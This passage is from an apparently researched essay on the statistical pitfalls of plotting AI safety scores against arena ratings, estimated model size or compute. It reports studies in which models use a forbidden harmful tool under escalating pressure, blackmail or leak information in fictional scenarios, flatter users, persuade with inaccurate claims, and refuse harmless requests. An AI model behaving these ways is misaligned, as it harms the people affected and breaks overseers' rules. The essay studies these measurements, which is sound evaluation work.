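| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers. Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary, since 70% were to prompts that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But refusals of flagged prompts also lost more often (43%) than they won (11%).

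The effect on a rating is easy to work out. Take a model that would otherwise win half its contests, but refuses 5% of prompts and wins only 10% of those. Its overall win rate is

0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 48%

and its rating changes by 400 × log₁₀(0.48/0.52) ≈ −14 points. This treats ties as losses. If ties count as half a win, an ethical refusal in Pasch's data scores 0.08 + 0.41/2 ≈ 0.29, and refusing 5% of prompts costs about 7 points.

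As with the hallucination rate in the Artificial Analysis index, the effect is small across the whole market but can be large among the leading models. Suppose refusals shift ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently of all other factors. If those other factors have a combined standard deviation of 100 points across the market, the correlation between rating and refusal rate is about −0.10. Among leading models, where their standard deviation might be only 15 points, the correlation is about −0.55. A safety test that rewards refusals would then show the most popular models as the least safe, because refusals raise a model's safety score and lower its rating.

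Pasch's comparison doesn't establish how much of the penalty the refusal itself causes, because prompts that attract refusals differ from other prompts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used a better suited design, comparing how often users sent another message after a model refused a request and after the same model answered a nearly identical one. This comparison is possible because language models choose their words partly at random. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other 6 it had no clear effect. Some users evidently dislike being refused, but leaving a conversation is different from voting, so these figures can't be converted into rating points.

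The penalty also falls more heavily on proprietary models. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena data and found that proprietary models gave better responses than open-weight ones but refused more often, and that these refusals let weaker open-weight models compete for risky prompts. The rating gap between the two groups therefore probably understates the gap in ability.

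People may not be good judges of when a model should refuse. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found in a user study that the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought the response was, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. Admitting ignorance is also unpopular. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, although an explanation made occasional refusals less annoying. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know could therefore lower its Elo rating, even though it would raise its score on the Artificial Analysis index.

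Flattery could have the opposite effect. Suppose people ask for an opinion of their own work in a tenth of prompts. If flattery raises a model's win rate on those prompts from 50% to 70%, its overall win rate rises from 50% to 52% and it gains 14 Elo points. On a test where a high score means little flattery, popular models would again look worse, whatever their size.

### Private testing and the dispute over it

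Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million contests involving 243 models. They found that the site let developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the result they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

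Choosing the best of k results inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. When the results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best one is on average

e_k × σ

above the mean, where e_k is 1.54 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation of this, but their text gives two different results: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the formula, these correspond to quite different values of σ, 65 and 27.

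LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. The site's own analysis finds that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage shrinks to zero as new votes come in. That is plausible if the tested versions' scores differ only by chance. The standard error after 3,000 votes is 347/√3,000 ≈ 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high.

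The researchers also tested this in practice by submitting two identical copies of their 8-billion-parameter model Aya Vision. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, but a developer that can publish the higher score still benefits. Two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter Aya Vision scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference of 38 points between models of the same size, though these margins also overlap slightly.

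New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from picking a version voters actually prefer. LMArena regards helping developers find that version as a benefit. This is a problem for a safety chart because the preferred version may flatter more or refuse less. Versions from one developer tend to be alike, which limits the gain. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related versions can require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

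Training on data from the site can help a developer even more. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% with 70% arena data, which corresponds to about 200 rating points with no change in size. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena replied that a language model judged these answers, not human voters, so the gain on the live site could differ.

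The site has since changed some of its rules. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test multiple versions privately, and the results of those they don't release stay private.

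### Ratings from different dates

A model's rating depends on when someone looked it up, so an analysis can't simply treat it as fixed, like the release date. The Bradley-Terry model assumes constant conditions across contests, but conditions on the site change. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

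Suppose a model wins 60% of contests in English and 40% in other languages against the same opponent. If 80% of prompts are in English, it wins 56% overall and leads by 42 Elo points. If half are in English, the two models are level. If the mix changed over time, a model that the site retired early would keep a rating based mostly on the earlier mix.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in contests, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change in the type of task, retiring one model halfway through altered the final ranking of the others. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's more recent policy, says that reweighting the contests keeps ratings unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of contests, but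 a retired model still gets no votes on current prompts.

The scoring rules also change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a new way of counting command-line failures on its separate agent leaderboard, which shifted many models' scores. A study should use ratings from one leaderboard on one day and state whether style control was on. Retired models would still be a problem, which is smallest when all the models in the study were active at the same time.

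### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, November 2025) provides the most direct comparison of arena ratings with a safety test. It is designed to measure what a model would do with a dangerous capability, separately from whether it has one. In each scenario, the model acts as an agent with a task and two simulated tools that could complete it. One tool is safe and the other is harmful. The instructions explicitly forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause.

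The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the error isn't its fault. If it hasn't used the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from more and more senior people. The six kinds of pressure include deadlines, financial losses and threats to replace the model. Combining these with 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or gaining resources) gives 5,874 tasks.

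The propensity score is the percentage of tasks in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over the four domains (lower is safer). Sehwag and colleagues also repeated the test after giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, without changing its function or the warnings.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
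| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
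| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures, because when asked, the models said in over 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the tool. The safety ranking depends heavily on whether the models are tested under pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the third safest model without pressure and the second least safe with it.

Sehwag and colleagues compared each model's safety under full pressure (100 minus the propensity score) with its LMArena rating. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity.

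Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.10 among 12 independent models runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so more popular models could be considerably safer or less safe on this test. With 12 models, a correlation must be at least 0.58 in either direction to differ significantly from zero, and an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 models. The real uncertainty is greater because models from the same developer tend to behave alike. All three Google models, for example, scored 68% or more.

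The result is evidence against a very close relationship, such as a correlation of 0.9, so a model with a high arena rating may not resist this kind of pressure.

The correlation with Elo ratings is even weaker evidence about size. If models that refuse more in ordinary conversation also resist the forbidden tool, their lower ratings would reduce the correlation and could hide a benefit of capability. Opposite trends in different model families could also cancel out. Llama 3.1 70B used the forbidden tool in 11 percentage points fewer tasks than Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 11 percentage points more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is presumably the smaller model.

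## Estimates of hidden size and training compute

Researchers can estimate a model's undisclosed size or training compute instead of using a stand-in. This plots the right quantity, but the error may be larger than the real differences between leading models. If the error comes from the same training whose effects a safety test measures, it can also create a false trend.

### Speed and price

A model with fewer active parameters can answer faster and more cheaply on the same chips. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2024) used speed and price to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI was serving the November 2024 version at 100 to 150 tokens a second per user, for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

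Erdil assumed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters and calculated the speed and cost of running scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. After allowing for profit, GPT-4o's speed and price suggested that it was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. That is 225 billion parameters, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion.

Erdil warns that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two. OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's size, and any error in the assumed size carries over to the estimate for GPT-4o. The calculation also treats GPT-4o as a smaller copy of GPT-4. If GPT-4o uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 does, it could have many more parameters than estimated and still run as fast.

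The estimate of about 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends even more on the assumed profit margin. Anthropic served the model at around 60 tokens a second for $15, and Erdil thought a very well optimised system might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. The lower estimate of 400 billion comes mainly from assuming that Anthropic charges well above cost.

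Estimates of this kind therefore share some problems with a price axis. A price cut like o3's would make a model look smaller even if its weights stayed the same.

### Compute from hardware or from benchmark scores

Training compute can be calculated from the hardware if the developer has disclosed enough about it. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chip-days by the chip's top speed, by the share of that speed the run achieved (the utilisation) and by the number of seconds in a day. Training iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip, which can do 125 × 10¹² operations a second. With a utilisation of 0.3,

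C = 2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

Large training runs typically reach 30–50% utilisation. At 50% the answer would be 1.35 × 10²², or two thirds higher.

For recent proprietary models, even the number of chips used in training is uncertain. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, it put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Compute estimates can still show that newer models don't always have larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

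When developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for the method's original purpose of finding models that might exceed 10²⁵ operations. But if a safety chart uses such an estimate, the model's benchmark performance determines its position on the "compute" axis, which creates the same problems as using a capability index. Researchers who take compute figures from a database should check how each one was obtained.

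### Counting obscure facts

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes estimate size from what a model knows. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year a small museum opened. Earlier research suggests that models can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the last includes one about which country contains the mountain Tadekho Hill (Canada). GPT-5 wrote some of the questions, but the harder ones came from the public database Wikidata and from records of computer scientists' publications, since a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know.

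Li assigned the tiers with six "landmark" models of increasing size, from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier is for questions that none of the six can answer.

A model's score A is its average share of correct answers across the tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, with N in billions of total parameters:

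A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

The fit is close, with an R² of 0.910 for models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Running the formula backwards turns a score into a size. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so

N = 10^((0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159) ≈ 4,700 billion

or 4.7 trillion parameters. Because the relationship is logarithmic, small changes in the score matter a lot. Ten more percentage points multiply the estimated size by about 4.3.

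To test the method, Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Even this range may be too narrow, because very few of the open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more.

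Some errors were much larger than the median. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B was estimated at about 490 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, was estimated at 18 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher with reasoning turned on, which would multiply its estimated size by 12 although the weights are the same. Reasoning usually raises scores much less, by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs.

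Among models that use only some of their parameters for each token, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.67) and active parameters explained 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC, who rechecked the first version of the paper, point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R². Active parameters were only about 13% worse when measured by the median error in predicted size.

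One clear advantage of the probes over ordinary benchmarks is that scores at a given size seem stable over time. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, probe scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If the Densing Law applied to obscure facts, these scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. By contrast, scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Among 30 models scored on both tests, size accounted for 52% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores and 90% of the variation in scores on Li's test.

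### The same answers, three different sizes

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and got about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

Two corrections account for the difference. Li originally deducted points for wrong answers, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. The code replaced these negative scores with zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and flattened the fitted line. A flatter line gives larger size estimates when extended to the best models. Sturb and LawrenceC also removed 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

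Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that given the spread of possible results "no single point estimate is honest". In the revised version, which gives the figure of 4.7 trillion, Li stopped deducting points for wrong answers and removed 89 faulty questions. Sturb and LawrenceC don't consider their own figure of 1.5 trillion reliable either, but take it as evidence that the method is sensitive to scoring choices. The finding that scores don't improve over time at a given size held in all their checks.

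### Remembering famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it remembers texts that almost every model has seen in training, since larger models remember them better. The model has to give the next word after a fragment of one of 37 famous works, such as *Hamlet* or the US Constitution. The fragments have six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, with 100 fragments of each length per text. The model gets five differently worded prompts for each fragment, and the fragment counts as remembered if at least one answer is correct.

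This gives an accuracy for every combination of text and length. Nikolić also calculates how far each accuracy exceeds the model's accuracy on four obscure texts, and then uses principal component analysis to reduce all 444 numbers to one score, z. For 19 open-weight models that use all their parameters for every token (dense models), size in billions of parameters followed

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

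with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. Half the predicted size therefore serves as a cautious lower bound.

A second method compares two models text by text and tests whether one is consistently more accurate. When one dense model was consistently more accurate than another, it was also the larger one about 90% of the time. If a proprietary model beats a dense model of known size, that size becomes another lower bound on the proprietary model's size, and Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds.

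The bounds held for all 16 open-weight models that use only some of their parameters at a time, but some were much closer to the true size than others. The bound for WizardLM-2 was 86% of its true size, while the bound for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, was 111 billion, or only 11%.

This variation weakens one of Nikolić's conclusions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, which Nikolić takes as a sign that OpenAI kept its models' size fixed while improving them in other ways. But if a bound can be anywhere from 11% to 86% of the true size, each model could have anywhere from about 130 billion to a trillion parameters. The largest dense models in the comparison have 405 billion parameters, so the second method can't give any model a higher bound than that.

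Lower bounds aren't much use as a horizontal axis, but they can expose an estimate that is too low.

### Why cautious models look smaller

Li's scoring gives no points for a wrong answer or a refusal (including "I don't know"). A model that declines a question therefore scores lower, and looks smaller, only if it could have answered correctly.

This appears to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of fifth-tier questions, while the older model refused 15%. On the calibration line, the drop in score corresponds to a fall in estimated size from 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion. Li thinks most of the gap comes from refusals, though the older model's answers can't prove that the newer one knows the same facts.

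Nikolić's results support Li's explanation. The table shows estimates for six proprietary models, calculated from their scores using Li's calibration line and 90% band, alongside Nikolić's lower bounds (B = billion, T = trillion).

| Model | Size from Li's probes | 90% band | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 390B | 120B–1.2T | 111B |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2T | 680B–6.9T | 111B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3T | 390B–4.0T | 433B |
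| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49B | 15B–157B | 405B |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78B | 24B–250B | 35B |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28B | 9B–88B | 49B |

For GPT-4o, the two methods' estimates are compatible with each other and with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters. For Claude Sonnet 4 they are clearly incompatible, since Nikolić's lower bound is more than twice the top of Li's range. The two methods also give opposite results on whether Claude Haiku grew or shrank between versions. Nikolić attributes this to Li's penalty for wrong answers, but the revised scoring has no such penalty and still shows the decline, which refusals alone could explain.

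The problem affects trends as well as single models. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li warns that the drop isn't evidence of smaller models, because the later versions refuse to answer far more often.

Deducting points for wrong answers makes cautious models look larger again, but the number of points deducted is arbitrary. Without a deduction, GPT-4.1 looks four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7. Deducting one point per wrong answer puts both at about 1.2 trillion parameters, and deducting two makes Claude Opus 4.7 look slightly larger. GPT-4.1's ranking depends heavily on the deduction because the model almost never declines to answer.

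### How errors in size change a slope

Suppose first that the errors are random. Let X be the true log₁₀(size) and u an error unrelated to anything else, so that the chart shows X + u. If safety rises by b points for every tenfold increase in true size, and nothing else varies with size, the least-squares line on the chart has

slope = b × var(X) / (var(X) + var(u))

The error adds to the variance of the axis but not to its covariance with safety, so the slope shrinks towards zero.

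Li's 90% band gives an idea of how much. A factor of 3.2 is 0.505 on a log₁₀ scale, and 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the error has a standard deviation of about 0.505/1.645 ≈ 0.31. Suppose the true sizes of a group of leading models have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is a factor of 2.5. The share of the slope that remains is

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.307²) ≈ 0.63

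A true effect of 10 points per tenfold increase would appear as about 6.3 points. The slope shrinks less when the models span a wider range of sizes. If the standard deviation of true sizes were 1, about 91% of the slope would remain.

If the errors are random and their variance is known, a researcher can correct the observed slope by dividing it by 0.63. Adding more models makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the shrinkage.

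Errors caused by refusals are worse because the training that leads a model to refuse can also affect its safety score. For example, developers might train four hypothetical models, each with a trillion parameters, to different levels of caution. This training would raise the models' safety scores but also make them decline some factual questions they could answer.

| Model | True size | Points lost to refusals on Li's test | Estimated size | Safety score |
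|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000B | 0 | 1,000B | 50 |
| B | 1,000B | 5 | 485B | 60 |
| C | 1,000B | 10 | 235B | 70 |
| D | 1,000B | 15 | 114B | 80 |

The safety score falls by about 32 points for every tenfold increase in estimated size, and the four models lie exactly on a line. A reader would conclude that larger models are much less safe, although all four are the same size.

The same error can hide real growth. If each model were twice as large as the one before, refusals would still make the four estimates fall from 1,000 billion parameters to about 910 billion, so the models would look almost equal in size.

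Dividing by 0.63 can't correct this kind of error. Leaving out the models that refuse most would reduce it, but that would select models by a behaviour closely related to what the safety test measures. It is safer to check each estimate against a method that depends less on refusals, such as Nikolić's, and to show the trend with and without the models the methods disagree on.

### Political persuasion at estimated compute

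*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) plots proprietary models at their estimated compute and also includes a group of models with known sizes and identical post-training. The study ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which a model tried to change their mind. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

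One group of open-weight Qwen and Llama models received the same additional training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The other group contained models post-trained by their own developers, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two Qwen chat models of known size.

Most of the compute figures for the proprietary models are Epoch AI's estimates. For GPT-4.5, the researchers multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had suggested that ratio.

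| Models in the fit | Change in persuasive effect per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Identical post-training | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| All | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive when post-training was identical. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the slope of persuasiveness against size was much smaller and could be zero. The two slopes differed by 1.41 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 2.76.

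Random errors in the compute estimates probably explain only a small part of this difference. Within each experiment, the second group's compute figures have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 on a log₁₀ scale. If the estimates were as noisy as Li's, about 80% of the slope would remain, and 1.83 would shrink to about 1.5. The interval is too wide to rule out this explanation, but differences in post-training are a more likely cause.

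Two versions of GPT-4o differed substantially in persuasiveness despite having the same estimated compute. The August 2024 version had a persuasive effect of 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.76. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training, although OpenAI hasn't published either version's size. On the trend line for all models, a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.19 points. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both thought to be considerably larger.

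The accuracy results are closer to an ordinary safety measure. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Larger models were reliably more accurate among those with identical post-training, but not among the others. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. The rate was about the same for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models with identical post-training, which took about 280 times less compute to train by these estimates. GPT-3.5 is more than two years older than GPT-4.5, but its inaccuracy rate was about 13 percentage points lower.

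The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version but less accurate, with a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower. Among the models with identical post-training, by contrast, greater scale raised both persuasiveness and accuracy.

The accuracy figures come from models instructed to persuade, and accuracy varied with the wording of the instructions. When the prompt told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It also made over 25 claims per conversation when told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

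Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the post-training of two Llama models directly, so they did not need to estimate any sizes. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used that reply at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points on average, about as much as a nearly twentyfold increase in compute would on the line for identically tuned models. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the Llama models on examples of successful persuasion raised accuracy by 4.9 points but hardly changed persuasiveness. With reply selection, Llama 3.1 8B was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose estimated compute is about 50 times greater.

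## Fitting one line through models from different developers

Most published charts draw a single trend line through models from several developers, which would be a problem even if every proprietary model's size were known accurately. This pooled fit mixes differences among each developer's own models with differences between developers, and the two can show opposite trends. The following example uses nine invented models from three developers.

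| Developer | Capability index | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 125, 130 | 60, 57, 54 |
| B | 130, 135, 140 | 75, 72, 69 |
| C | 140, 145, 150 | 90, 87, 84 |

Within each of the three developers, safety falls by 0.6 points per index point, but a least-squares line through all nine models rises by 1.08 points per index point, with a correlation of 0.79. Someone who saw only that line would miss the decline within each developer and conclude that more capable models are safer.

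Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) shows that it can affect continuous measurements as well as categories. Accounting for a third variable, in this case the developer, can reverse, weaken or strengthen the association between two others.

The pooled slope is a weighted average:

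pooled slope = λ × (slope between developer averages) + (1 − λ) × (slope within developers)

λ is the share of the variation along the axis that lies between the developers' averages. In the example those averages are (125, 57), (135, 72) and (145, 87), which gives a slope of 1.5 between developers. λ is 0.8, so the pooled slope is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 1.08.

The weights depend on which models the companies sell. If all three companies sold models with indices of 125, 135 and 145, and safety followed the same line within each company, λ would be 0 and the pooled slope would be −0.6. The pooled line in this example rises when more than 29% of the variation in the index lies between developers.

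Pooling can also hide a trend without reversing it. Besides their harmful instructions, Nakao and Takemoto gave their 72 models harmless versions of the same instructions and counted how many each model refused. The rank correlation between violations and needless refusals was only −0.10 across all the models, but −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Within each of these families, the safer models refused harmless instructions more often. The pooled correlation hides this tradeoff between safety and helpfulness because the families have very different violation rates, from an average of 13.5% for Claude to 80.7% for Llama.

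### What differs between developers

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) compared 18 models from six developers on 18 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery and overconfidence. Each question was a short passage with a blank and five options for filling it, scored from 1 to 5. For 14 of the behaviours, one end of the scale was clearly a fault. The five developers with results on all 14 ranked in a fairly consistent order, with Anthropic first or second on 13 and Meta last on 10.

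Bosnjakovic lists training data, architecture, how the model splits text into tokens, post-training and system configuration as possible causes of such differences between developers, and notes that the study can't separate them. Companies also differ in how much they spend on safety training and in what they want their models to refuse. A strict refusal policy can raise a model's safety score while lowering its Elo rating or an estimate of its hidden size, which can move the model along both axes of a chart.

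A company's average can depend as much on which of its models are tested as on how it trains them. Meta's poor average is largely due to Llama 3.1 8B. Without that small model, Meta moves from fifth to third on false balance (treating well-supported and poorly supported claims as equals). On the same measure, Llama 3.3 70B did better than every Anthropic model tested. The companies' models also weren't matched for capability, since Google's were mostly Flash models while Anthropic's included a flagship.

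The grader can also create score differences between developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own developer. A safety test with a single judge model may therefore favour the judge's developer.

### How many independent models a study has

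Models from one developer often share data and training methods, and sometimes a common parent. A fourth Claude model therefore tells a researcher less than the first model from a new company would. A standard formula converts the number of models into an effective number of independent ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models and m is the number per developer. In this formula ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in safety scores that lies between developers (and not Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same symbol). For 24 models from four developers with ρ = 0.6, the effective n is

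24 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 6

Testing more models from the same four companies hardly helps, while testing models from new developers helps much more. With 40 models from each of the four companies, the 160 models would count as 6.6 independent models, and that number can never exceed 4/0.6 ≈ 6.7.

| ρ | 24 models from 4 developers | 24 models from 12 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 18.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
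| 0.8 | 4.8 | 13.3 |

Bosnjakovic's results suggest that realistic values of ρ are roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Depending on the behaviour, the standard deviation of the developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the typical standard deviation among one developer's models. Some of the spread in those averages is chance, because each developer had about three models, and the range for ρ excludes that part.

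The formula is exact for an average score. For the slope of a trend line, ρ has to be multiplied by the intraclass correlation of the variable on the horizontal axis, which is the share of its variation that lies between developers. If that share is half for the index, the 24 models in the first calculation count as 24/(1 + 5 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 9.6 independent models. A pooled slope is therefore least reliable when each developer's models have similar index values.

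Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that answered the same language questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges counted as about two. These figures measure mistakes on individual questions, so they can't serve as the ρ for whole-model safety scores, but they suggest the table above is optimistic.

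Kim and colleagues measured how often models from the same company make the same errors, using 349 open-weight models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. In a second dataset, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, a similarity that grouping models by company would miss. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

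### From 21 models to 40

Wang, Han and colleagues show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) how much a pooled correlation can depend on which models are in the sample. They took 22 models that nine developers had released in 2024 and 2025, ran two tests on them in the same way, and got usable results for 21. The tests were 500 questions from MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Their capability measure is the average of a model's standardised scores on the two tests. It had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success on simulated retail-service tasks, so it captures some practical ability.

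Each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Its misalignment safety score is the share of decisions in which it did neither. Mistral Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%.

Among the 21 models, the more capable ones tended to be less safe (rank correlation −0.44). In July 2026 the researchers added 19 models in two batches, which brought the number of developers to 12.

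| Models | Number | Capability and misalignment safety | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
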